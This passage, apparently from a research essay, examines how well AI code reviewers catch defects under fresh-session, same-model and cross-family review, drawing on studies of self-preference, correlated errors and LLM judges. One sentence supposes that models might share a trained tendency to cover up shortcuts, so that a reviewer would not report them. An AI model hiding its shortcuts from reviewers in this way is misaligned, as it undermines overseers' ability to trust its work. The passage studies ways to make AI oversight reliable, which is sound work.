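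Reasoning models have a small blind spot or none. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had retrained on reasoning examples recovered from 91.6% of errors in its own replies to school maths problems, and from 88.9% of the same errors when they appeared in the user's message, though a smaller model with similar training still had a 49% blind spot on the easiest questions. Song cites the 64.5% figure to support fresh sessions, but it was measured on an older kind of model than current coding agents use. However, Khullar and colleagues found self-attribution bias in reasoning models too. Recovering from an error while writing is a different task from grading finished work, so a model that recovers well can still grade leniently.

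A model can also recover from an error without pointing it out. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserted errors into the reasoning of models from the DeepSeek-R1 family. On school maths problems, the models reached the right answer in 55% to 78% of cases while leaving the error in their reasoning, and openly corrected it in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B openly backtracked in 42.7%. Silent recovery is enough for someone who only wants the answer, but a reviewer has to report the error.

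The main weakness of the 64.5% figure as a guide to review is that Tsui chose the errors. When Tsui put models' real errors into the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Nobody had asked the models to look for mistakes, so they may know enough to catch more of their own errors than this. But the result suggests that a fresh view of the work helps much less with real mistakes than with planted ones. A model that makes a mistake because it misunderstands something will often misunderstand it again.

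*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) found a similar gap in training. Its models learned to correct the artificial errors in their training examples, but not the errors they tended to make themselves. Tsui had trained a small Llama model on 5,306 examples of correction and cut the blind spot by 76.0%, but measured the improvement on inserted errors.

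### A direct test of fresh-session review

Asking a model to check and revise its answer can make the answer worse. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of materials science, five models that do not reason before answering reviewed their own solutions. They corrected 233 wrong answers but changed 342 right answers to wrong ones, which lowered accuracy by 2.1%. The loss was largest on the easy questions, where the models had more right answers to lose.

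Song tested whether a fresh session provides one. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of work in Korean: ten Python programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each then received five planted errors, 150 in all, such as a function that counted Saturdays as working days. The same model reviewed every piece under four conditions, three times each. The results in version 2 of Song's paper were:

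| Review | What the reviewer saw | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fresh session | The work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| One same-session review | The full history | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with the request | The work and the original prompt | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Second same-session review | The full history and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

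The fresh session scored 6.9 points higher than a second review in the same session, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.004). It scored 1.5 points higher than a single same-session review, but that difference was not significant (p = 0.26). It found slightly fewer of the planted errors than the single review and came out ahead because it raised fewer false alarms. These results favour a new session for a programmer who has already had a review in the original session and wants another, but they don't clearly show where to have a first review.

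The first version of the paper made two stronger claims, that the fresh session beat all three alternatives and that the ranking held in every run. Song found problems with both while reusing the records for a later study of cross-model review.

One concerned the records. Claude had copied the reviews into structured files, and nobody had kept the raw output. In the third run of single same-session reviews, 92% of the descriptions of findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Song could not confirm that these descriptions were unedited review output, and excluded the run. It had the lowest F1 for that condition, 19.4%, so excluding it raised the condition's average from 24.5% to 27.1%. With the run included, the fresh session's lead over the single review would have been significant.

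The other problem was that the first version had calculated significance from the first run alone. The fresh session scored 37.2% in that run, 25.0% in the second and 23.7% in the third. It ranked first only in the first run, and in the third it did no better than the repeated same-session review, which scored 23.9%.

Language confounds even the surviving result, because the same-session reviewers wrote in Korean and the fresh ones in English. Claude may reason better in English, which would favour the fresh reviewers, but the scoring program matched keywords against a Korean list of errors, which would penalise them. Song did not measure either effect.

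The design may also have missed much of the bias. The errors were planted rather than made by Claude during the work, and Khullar and colleagues found that self-attribution bias is strongest on a model's real output. Song also ran every review, including the same-session ones, through a tool that starts a separate session. If the history reached the reviewer as pasted text rather than as its own earlier turns, none of the four conditions had the setup that produces the bias. The small difference between a fresh session and a single same-session review is therefore weak evidence that the two are equally good in practice.

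### What the reviewer loses with the conversation

A conversation that biases a reviewer can also contain facts the reviewer needs. Suppose a programmer and an agent agree that pending chat commands should expire after 60 seconds, but the agent writes five minutes in the design. A reviewer who sees only the design can understand it fully and still approve the wrong expiry time.

This example comes from *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (Farrag, 2026). The name refers to a method from Google in which one agent, the elephant, develops a design over a long conversation, and fresh agents, the goldfish, review the design without seeing that conversation. Farrag planted nine defects in each of 47 software designs and wrote a conversation to go with each one. In each design, three defects left out a decision made in the conversation, three contradicted a requirement found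 only in the conversation, and three could be found from the document alone.

A Claude Opus model reviewed every design in fresh sessions, with and without the conversation. Farrag also tested Google's released tool, which uses a series of reviewers and is the last column here:

| Planted defect | One reviewer, with conversation | One reviewer, without it | Google's five-stage review, without it |
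|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Omitted decision | 94.8% | 62.4% | 53.9% |
| Conflict with the conversation | 98.3% | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| Visible in the document | 87.5% | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The 0.2% is a result of the study's design, because Farrag discarded any conflict that a reviewer could spot from the document alone. The omitted decisions are more informative because Farrag did not filter them this way. Access to the conversation raised detection of these omissions by 32 points, or roughly one more per document.

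Reading the conversation did not measurably hurt the reviewer's performance on the visible defects, even though the prompt presented it as the reviewer's own earlier exchange. This need not contradict the argument for a clean context, because the reviewer had not written the design, and Khullar and colleagues found that telling a model that something is its own has little effect. The conversations were also tidy. Most ran to about 2,000 words and stated each decision once, whereas a real session might contain abandoned ideas and an incorrect diagnosis. On 15 designs with conversations of about 10,000 words, the reviewer still found 92% of the omissions.

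The earlier advice to withhold the builder's diagnosis therefore needs a qualification. A reviewer may be better off without the builder's reasons for thinking the fix is correct, but it needs to know what the user asked for and agreed to. Farrag suggests that a short record of decisions could supply this without the whole transcript, but did not test one.

Cognition deals with the problem after the review. Its reviewer works from a clean context, and the coding agent then filters the findings using what it knows about the user's instructions. Cognition says this filtering is key to avoiding endless loops of changes and work that the user did not ask for. But it could bring back some of the original bias, because the coding agent decides which criticisms of its own work to accept in the same conversation where it did the work.

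### Do sceptical instructions help?

A fresh session also lets a team give the reviewer its own role, such as finding every flaw, or divide the review among several specialist roles. The effect of these instructions is easier to isolate than the effect of a new model, because the team can keep the model the same.

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models short programs with written requirements and asked whether each program met them. One prompt asked only for a verdict, and the most elaborate one also asked for an explanation and a fix. Averaged over models and tests, the models rejected 41.9% of correct programs with the verdict-only prompt and 60.7% with the elaborate one. This looked like a serious problem for any reviewer with detailed instructions to find and repair faults.

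*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated the experiment with six newer models and found a much smaller effect. Part of the original problem was that the tests for one of the three collections of programs defined their checks but never ran them, so every program that loaded passed. Farrag removed the programs with unreliable labels and found a false rejection rate of 10.6% with the simple prompt and 16.0% with the elaborate one.

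Farrag found that many of those rejections were right, because the supposedly correct programs failed on some inputs. With the labels corrected again, false rejections rose only from 3.7% to 5.9%, or about two extra false alarms in 100 changes of which 90 are sound. False acceptances barely changed, going from 1.0% to 0.8%.

The elaborate prompt therefore made the reviewers a little stricter but not noticeably better at finding defects. They had little room to improve, because the programs were short and the reviewers nearly always caught the defects. But the prompt did make the reviews more useful. When a reviewer correctly rejected a defective program, its proposed fix passed the tests 93.1% of the time.

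The choice of model mattered more than the prompt. Before the final label correction, GLM 5.3 Flash rejected 1.9% of the correct programs with the simple prompt, and GPT-6 Luna rejected 24.8%. The elaborate prompt changed each model's rate by at most 3.3 percentage points. Some of the gap between the models could come from real defects that GPT-6 Luna noticed.

Dividing the review among several personas did not help find planted defects in Farrag's study of designs. Google's tool runs five stages, including a test of whether a reader can understand the design, a technical critique and a check that it is ready to build. The tool found 44.9% of the planted defects, against 50.4% for one ordinary reviewer without the conversation. Under an earlier version of the scoring rules, that difference was too small to rule out chance. The tool also took about nine minutes, compared with two for the single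 reviewer.

Three ordinary reviews, combined, found 54.4% and still took less machine time than the five-stage review. However, they give the reader about 69 findings before duplicates are removed, compared with 21 in the tool's report. Giving the ordinary reviewer a list of the kinds of defect to look for made little difference. It found 62.4% of the omitted decisions with the list and 62.9% without it, and 88.4% of the visible defects with the list and 84.4% without it.

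Rajasekaran's experiments at Anthropic give more support for separating roles, but they changed several things at once. Rajasekaran had a single agent, and then a team of a planner, a builder and an evaluator, create a program for making retro video games. Both used Claude Opus 4.5. The single agent's program looked plausible, but its games did not respond to the controls. The team's games worked, at more than 20 times the cost. However, the planner had written a much longer specification and the evaluator could click through the running program, so the separate role was only one possible reason for the improvement.

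Early versions of the evaluator also tended to test superficially and miss unusual cases. Even after Rajasekaran tuned its prompt, it overlooked bugs in features it had not tested thoroughly. When Opus 4.6 arrived, the builder could do many tasks reliably without the evaluator, though the evaluator still helped with the hardest ones.

Telling reviewers to attack the work does not guarantee a correct verdict. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a search for security flaws in which more than 80 agents, some specifically assigned to refute the findings, unanimously endorsed a supposed flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. The flaw would have let an attacker decrypt messages by watching how the software handled malformed ones, but a single practical test showed that it did not exist.

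### What a new session leaves unchanged

A new session changes the text the model reads but not its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds. UT Austin's slides likewise describe the new context as "not automatically smarter". The reviewer has the same gaps in knowledge as the builder. Any self-preference that comes from the model recognising its own style also remains, because the style is in the code.

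Ordinary bugs may not require a different model. In a small experiment in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude reviewed functions written by a Claude model, without seeing a specification, and found all five bugs in each of five attempts. It did worse on bugs that broke a business convention the code did not mention. Detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how many clues remained in the code. The samples were tiny, and Claude had proposed the experiment's design. Still, the failures are easy to explain, because logical code can break a rule that appears nowhere in the material, leaving the reviewer no sign of the error.

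A reviewer in a fresh session can also still see the builder's account of the work. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off? (2026)* tested review agents on real bugs, including one in Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers. A code comment and the description of the change both stated the intended behaviour, but the code failed to implement it. The fresh session removed the earlier conversation but left this misleading explanation in place. Changing the model did not help either, since every model tested endorsed the faulty condition.

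Repeating the review in a fresh session gives a model another chance to notice something, but it doesn't supply missing information. Farrag's ordinary reviewer examined each design in three separate sessions. Of the 141 omitted decisions, it found 79 in all three sessions, 19 in one or two, and 43 in none. The same model found 85% of those 43 when it had the conversation, so it had missed most of them because it lacked information. Further fresh sessions with the same document would probably have missed most of them again.

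The value of self-review also depends on how much checking the builder has already done. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) reports opposite outcomes when GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed their own drafts, and suggests that GPT-5.5 had left more errors that were easy to catch.

In the cache example, a reviewer in a fresh session could still approve the wrong key if a comment said user numbers were unique, or if nobody had mentioned that two companies can both have a user 7. Better information would address both problems, whichever model did the review. But even with all the facts, the model might fail, session after session, to think of testing two companies with the same user number. A different model would then be worth trying, provided it did not have the same gap.

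## Do models from different families make different mistakes?

Suppose the agent in the cache example chose the wrong key because it believed user numbers were unique across the whole service. Even an impartial copy of the same model is likely to believe this too and approve the key. Copies could also share a bad disposition from training, such as a tendency to cover up shortcuts, and then the reviewer would be no more likely than the builder to report a shortcut.

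A model from another family was trained differently and may not have learned the same misconceptions as the builder. But developers train their models on much of the same public text and code, so a misconception common in that material could end up in every family.

### The arithmetic of a second reviewer

Suppose two reviewers check the same changes. The first misses a share p of the defects, and the second misses a share q. If their misses are independent, both miss p × q of the defects. If they tend to miss the same ones, the share is larger:

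P(both miss) = pq + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

Here r is the correlation between the reviewers' misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the reviewers miss exactly the same defects.

If each reviewer misses 60% of defects and the misses are independent, 36% of defects escape both reviewers. If the correlation r is 0.5, the second term adds 12 percentage points (0.5 × 24%), and 48% escape. One reviewer would catch 40 defects in 100. Adding an independent reviewer raises that to 64, but adding a correlated one raises it only to 52, so a correlation of 0.5 halves the benefit of the second review.

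The formula also shows how independence trades off against ability. Keep the first reviewer, which misses 60%, and vary the second:

| Second reviewer | Misses alone | Correlation with the first | Defects that escape both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Similar to the first | 60% | 0.5 | 48% |
| More independent | 60% | 0.3 | 43% |
| More able | 50% | 0.5 | 42% |
| More independent but weaker | 70% | 0.3 | 49% |

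A weaker model from another family can therefore make different mistakes and still be no improvement.

The same arithmetic applies to a builder and its only reviewer. Suppose the builder gets 20% of changes wrong and the reviewer misjudges 20% of all changes. If their errors are independent, 4% of changes are defective and pass review, so the reviewer catches four-fifths of the builder's mistakes. If r is 0.5, 12% are defective and pass, so the reviewer catches only two-fifths.

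When one model repeats a review, r can be very high. In Farrag's study of software designs, r works out to about 0.8 between fresh sessions for the omitted decisions, though much of this came from missing information that a different model would also have lacked.

### Programs that fail together

Engineers tested a similar idea on human programmers decades ago. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and uses the output most of them agree on. This makes the system much more reliable if the versions rarely fail on the same input.

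Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They then ran every program on a million random test cases, and 23 of the programs passed more than 99.9% of them. Two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, compared with about 126 times expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent.

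The students were told not to discuss the work, but some parts of the problem led several of them to make the same mistake. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because the comparison has limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson suggested that compilers and tests may catch the mistakes peculiar to one programmer and miss the ones that several programmers make. If that is also true of AI-written code, the defects that remain at review are the ones another model is most likely to share.

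In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI. They gave the original specification to five coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini, which ran 23 models in total and wrote programs in three languages. Forty-eight of the programs passed a first screening. Two or more of these failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent.

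Most of the faulty programs made the same geometric mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they computed the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Agents from different companies made this mistake. Of the 158 pairs of programs from different agents in which both programs failed at least once, 87 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.

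However, none of the 11 Codex programs failed in any of the million cases. A team whose builder used the wrong circle might have benefited from a Codex review, but it could also have chosen another unrelated model that made the same mistake. The experiment covers one task, with one attempt for each combination of agent, model and language, which is too little evidence to rank the agents.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used a wider range of tasks. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming-contest problems. The team discarded programs that could not pass a few basic tests, then compared which tests each remaining program failed. Programs from different models failed the same tests much more often than chance would predict, and programs from the same model did so even more often.

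To show the effect of shared failures, they simulated majority votes among three programs and compared the improvement with what independent failures would have allowed. Three programs from the same model achieved 27% of that possible improvement, and sets drawn from different models achieved 44%. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, even when it asked for an unconventional solution. Teams that give one model several personas may therefore not get independent opinions.

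Using different models helped more on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows. Failures overlapped more on these inputs in general, but the gap in overlap between same-model and different-model pairs roughly doubled. A reviewer is also most useful on edge cases, because the builder's own tests are likely to cover the ordinary inputs. Even so, no combination of models beat the best single model, GPT-oss-120B, which solved 98% of its problems alone. The best combination paired it with GPT-4.1-mini and solved 97%.

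### Wrong in the same way

Two models that both get a question wrong could still give different wrong answers. This matters when a reviewer works out its own answer and compares it with the builder's, because the comparison will reveal a mistake unless the reviewer has made the same one.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. Helm's leaderboard had 71 models, and the one run by the AI platform Hugging Face had 349. When two models on Helm were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

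Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. A shared base architecture, which the team could identify only on Hugging Face, added another 8 points. But more accurate models also agreed more, whoever made them. In the team's regression, agreement rises by about 13 points on Helm and 5 on Hugging Face when both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average. On Helm, two strong models from different companies would typically agree on wrong answers more often than two average models from the same company.

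Models from different companies may also not be independent. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

The same team then used strong models as judges, treating each judge's own answers as the answer key. Every judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever the judge had made the same mistake. The judge never read the other model's text, so it could not recognise or prefer a familiar style. Shared mistakes alone can therefore make a reviewer look biased towards related models.

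Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked at judges that do read the answers. They first needed a measure of similarity that does not simply rise with accuracy, since two models that are nearly always right will nearly always agree. Theirs has the form

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

where chance agreement is what two unrelated models with the same accuracies would show. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. By chance, both would be right on 64% and would pick the same wrong option on about 1%, for a total of 65%. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is (80 − 65) ÷ (100 − 65), or about 0.43. The full version uses the probability a model gives to each option instead of only its final choice.

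Nine judges then marked the written answers of 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the team adjusted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct. It marked only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's answers as correct, although that model scored 10 points higher than Qwen2.5-7B on a multiple-choice version of the test. Either favouritism or shared mistakes could produce this result.

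Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes. They compared each model only with models of similar ability from other developers, so having the same developer cannot explain the trend. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports a similar result for seven models making simulated trading decisions, and also accounts for whether two models have the same provider.

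If the trend holds for code, choosing a reviewer from a different family will help less as models improve. Nogueira and colleagues found the reverse in the programs they studied. Weak models tended to share simple faults, such as an algorithm too slow for large inputs, while the strongest models avoided those faults and made more distinctive mistakes. The kind of test may explain the difference. A multiple-choice question offers only a few wrong answers, and one may be especially tempting, whereas a program can go wrong in many ways. An error in the answer key would also make strong models look alike, because they would all be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer.

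### How much does a different family help?

Two studies compare how strongly models' errors correlate within and between families. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Josef Chen (2026) tested 15 models from nine providers, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a mix of standard questions and on a harder set called MMLU-Pro. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 open models judge whether fixed claims were true. They read each model's verdict from its internal activity using a probe, a simple classifier trained for that task, and compared two types of probe.

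| Errors measured | Correlation within a family | Correlation between families |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mixed questions (Chen) | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Harder questions (Chen) | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| True-or-false claims, first probe (Gorbett and colleagues) | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| True-or-false claims, second probe (Gorbett and colleagues) | 0.42 | 0.35 |

Errors were always slightly less correlated between models from different families than between models from the same family. If two reviewers each miss 60% of defects, lowering the correlation between their misses by 0.1 lets the pair catch 2.4 more defects per 100. If reviewers' misses behaved like these errors, a pair from different families would catch 0.5 to 2.5 more defects per 100 than an equally able pair from the same family.

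Gorbett and colleagues also counted how often both models in a pair accepted the same false claim. With the first probe, this happened for 9.8% of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in mixed pairs, whose models came from different families. With the second, mixed pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. The comparison was slightly unfair to mixed pairs because two of the five families had only one model each, both relatively inaccurate, and these could appear only in mixed pairs. Without those two models, the rate with the second probe was 8.4% for both kinds of pair.

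The formula shows why the lower correlation reduced shared acceptances so little. About half of them would have occurred even if the errors had been independent, and using a different family does not reduce that half. Shared acceptance varied far more between individual pairs than between same-family and different-family pairs, ranging from 0.5% to 29% across models and datasets. A team would learn more from testing its own builder and reviewer together than from checking which companies made them.

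#### Adding more reviewers

If one reviewer from another family is not enough, a team could add several more. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much information such a panel contains. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

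effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

The first five judges provided about two effective votes, and the other four added 0.2. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, because Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and deliberately included many items on which those people disagreed.

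Pairwise correlations also don't determine how often a whole panel misses the same defect. For example, suppose three reviewers each miss two of four defects. Reviewer A misses defects 1 and 2, and reviewer B misses 1 and 3. If reviewer C misses 1 and 4, all three miss defect 1. If C instead misses 2 and 3, at least one reviewer catches each defect. In both cases, each pair of reviewers shares exactly one miss, so every pairwise correlation is zero.

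Chen found that models all fail on the same problem more often than the correlations between pairs of models imply. In a test of 67 models from 21 providers, every model failed on the same 5.2% of maths problems, while the pairwise correlations implied only about 2%. The 5.2% figure is rough because it depends on just 17 problems, but the same pattern appeared on programming tasks, where all the models tested failed on the same 7.9%. A reviewer chosen from these models is unlikely to help much with the tasks they all failed.

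Correlations between models' errors can be even higher outside maths and code. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model when forecasting real events. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters.

### Do models check other families' answers better?

Most of this evidence concerns the mistakes models make when they do a task themselves. A reviewer sees the finished work, and might notice a mistake that it would have made as the builder. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) measured checking directly in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* They call the model that answers a problem the solver, and the model that judges the answer the verifier.

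Their main experiment used 21 open models from four groups: Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1. All were post-trained, meaning that after the initial training on large amounts of text, their developers had trained them further to follow instructions or to reason. The models answered problems from nine collections covering school and competition maths, science, general knowledge, common sense, Sudoku, matrix multiplication and a type of logic puzzle. Each model then judged answers from itself, other models in its family and models in other families, reasoning in writing before giving a verdict of correct or incorrect.

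#### Verifier gain

Lu and colleagues compared the pairs by verifier gain, which is the percentage of accepted answers that are right minus the percentage of all the solver's answers that are right. Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time, and a verifier accepts 90% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the verifier accepts 54 right ones and 24 wrong ones, so 69% of the accepted answers are right and the gain is 9 percentage points. If the verifier accepts only 30% of the wrong answers, that number falls from 24 to 12, so 82% of the accepted answers are right and the gain is 22 points.

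The gain estimates how much the solver's results would improve if it kept trying until the verifier accepted an answer. The team tested this on 144 pairs of models, with up to ten attempts at each problem, and the predicted and actual improvements matched well. A coding agent that revises its work until a reviewer approves it works similarly, except that it also sees the reviewer's comments.

The measure ignores the harm of rejecting good work. A verifier that accepted 10% of the right answers and 1% of the wrong ones would have a gain of 34 points with the same solver, but it would reject about 94% of all answers, so a team would probably turn it off.

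#### The results

Verifier gain was smallest when models checked their own answers, slightly larger when they checked answers from other models in their family, and largest when they checked answers from other families. Models that were better at solving problems were not better at improving their own answers. They were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and other models in their family, and slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

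The contrast was greatest for Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, the strongest reasoning models. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models gain little from checking their own answers because they already do so while solving the problem. The team found phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek-R1's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. These phrases show that a model paused to reconsider, but its check may still have missed errors.

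The team also tested twelve Qwen models that had not been post-trained, to compare models before and after post-training. Post-training raised the accuracy of Qwen3 solvers by 35.4 percentage points and made the models better at verifying answers from other families. But it lowered the gain from self-verification and made the models more likely to accept their own wrong answers. This fits the team's explanation, since the reasoning training may have taught the models to check their work while solving a problem.

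**However, the solvers' ability could explain part of the pattern.** The verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones gained 22 points with a solver that was right 60% of the time. With a solver that is right 90% of the time, it accepts 81 right answers and 3 wrong ones out of every 100, so 96% of the accepted answers are right and the gain is only 6 points. A strong model that checks itself is checking a strong solver. When it checks other families, many of the solvers are weaker, so its gain would be higher even if family made no difference.

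The false acceptance rate does not depend on how many answers are wrong, but it could still be higher for strong solvers because their mistakes may be subtler, as with GPT-5's programs. A cleaner test would give the same wrong answers to two equally able verifiers, one from the solver's family and one from another.

To get closer to a cause, Lu and colleagues used a separate program to score how similar in meaning the solutions from 12 of the smaller models were. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resembled their own. This was true even when the two models came from different families, and in those pairs verifier gain also fell as similarity rose. They conclude that teams should choose a verifier that "thinks differently" from the solver, whatever its name. But similarity may not be the cause, because two accurate models will often write similar solutions when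 both are right, and an accurate solver leaves less room for gain. The experiment also cannot show whether verifiers accept wrong answers because they favor familiar reasoning, as in the studies of self-preference, or because both models make the same mistake.

The families in this experiment are not fully separate either. Lu and colleagues count Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as different families, though both come from Alibaba, and the DeepSeek models of this size are Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek retrained. If related models share mistakes, counting them as cross-family would understate the benefit of an unrelated verifier.

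Verifiers helped most with maths, Sudoku and logic puzzles, where checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. They helped less with factual questions, where the verifier needs the same knowledge as the solver. Code review involves both kinds of problem. A reviewer can trace a loop to see whether it stops one step too early, but in the cache example it has to know, or find out, that two companies can each have a user 7.

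None of the nine collections involved writing software. The largest model had 72 billion parameters, the answers were short enough to mark automatically, and the verifier gave one verdict without running anything or exchanging comments with the solver. A coding agent's reviewer may have to search a large codebase for an unreported fault. Differences in knowledge between models could matter more in that setting, or they could matter less than how thoroughly the reviewer searches.

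## Does a reviewer from another family find more defects?

Some companies already offer cross-family review as a feature. Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line coding agent, has a reviewer named Rubber Duck that deliberately uses a different model from the one running the session, according to GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent*. Copilot can consult it after drafting a plan, after making a complex change, or after writing tests but before running them.

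GitHub tested Rubber Duck on SWE-Bench Pro, a collection of difficult coding problems from open-source projects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with GPT-5.4 as its reviewer closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet alone and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6. On problems that span at least three files and normally take 70 or more steps, the pair scored 3.8% higher than Sonnet alone. In one case, the reviewer found that new code no longer wrote a stored value that three files still read.

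GitHub compared the pair only with Claude models working alone. As at mabl, the gain could therefore come from having any second review or from having a better reviewer. The published comparison doesn't include a fresh Sonnet session or Opus as the reviewer. In May, GitHub (2026) added a Claude reviewer for sessions that use a GPT model.

Microsoft's tests of a similar feature have the same gap. Its Researcher agent writes reports, and Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot’s Researcher Agent Now Uses GPT and Claude* quotes the company as saying that GPT drafts and Claude reviews. Microsoft's *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026) reports gains over the single-model version on 100 research tasks, including 3.3 points for breadth and depth and 2.6 for factual accuracy. But the single-model version had no separate reviewer, and the second model also produced an improved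 version of the report, so having the same model write a second version might have helped too.

In *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents*, Xu and Chen (2026) had Claude and Codex review each other's answers to 20 questions about a codebase. Six of Codex's ten reviews contained a finding that mattered, as did two of Claude's ten. The questions differed between the two directions, a Claude model decided which findings mattered, and no model reviewed its own family's answers. The pilot therefore can't show what a second family adds.

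### A comparison with same-model review

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) includes the missing control. It extends Song's earlier experiment on fresh sessions and uses the same 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of work that Song's logs attribute to Claude Opus 4.6.

Song distinguishes four kinds of independence. A reviewer has context independence if it cannot see the conversation that produced the work, and temporal independence if it reviews once, with no memory of an earlier review. Structural independence means the reviewer is not subordinate to the builder and so has no reason to defer to it. Model independence means only that the reviewer is a different model, which may still share training data and mistakes with the builder. Song's earlier studies varied the first three within one model, and this study adds the fourth.

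Three models supplied 540 new reviews: GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each reviewed every piece three times with the user's original request and three times without it. With the 360 Claude reviews from the earlier experiment, that made ten conditions and 900 sessions. Leaving out Claude's reviews in the original session, the F1 scores were:

| Reviewer, in a fresh session | With the request | Without the request |
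|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 32.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.8% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.0% | 27.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (the builder's model) | 23.8% | 28.6% |

GPT-5.4's best score was 3.7 points above Claude's best. The difference was not statistically significant, but 30 pieces of work are too few to rule out a useful difference. The three outside reviewers differed from one another by up to 8.3 points. A team that replaced Claude with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a reviewer from another family, would have missed some defects that Claude caught.

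F1 understates GPT-5.4's advantage for a team that mainly wants to avoid missing defects. Without the request, GPT-5.4 found 39.8% of the planted errors and Claude found 27.1%. GPT-5.4 lost most of that lead in the F1 score because it reported more findings that matched no planted error. Song's scoring counts these as false alarms, though some may have been real defects.

The detailed results also suggest that a reviewer's ability matters more than its family. One type of planted error caused problems only in a real environment, as the cache leak does. GPT-5.4 found 26% to 31% of these errors, compared with 9% to 18% in every other condition. The Gemini models also come from a different family than the builder, but they did no better than Claude.

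#### Code and documents

The averages hide a reversal between types of work:

| Work under review | Claude, without the request | Gemini 2.5 Pro, without the request | GPT-5.4, without the request | GPT-5.4, with the request |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Code | 40.7% | 23.4% | 29.8% | 37.2% |
| Technical tutorials | 24.5% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 42.1% |
| Presentation scripts | 20.7% | 25.6% | 25.8% | 15.4% |

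All six cross-family conditions beat all four Claude conditions on the tutorials, but Claude came first on code. Song suggests that a model may understand its own programming patterns better than another model does, and recommends same-model review for projects that are mostly code.

That recommendation is stronger than the evidence, because Claude led on code by raising fewer false alarms. GPT-5.4 with the request found slightly more of the errors in code than Claude without it (40.0% against 36.7%), but its precision was lower (35.6% against 46.9%). Each category also contains only ten pieces of work, and Song reports no margins of error for these scores.

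### What two reviews find together

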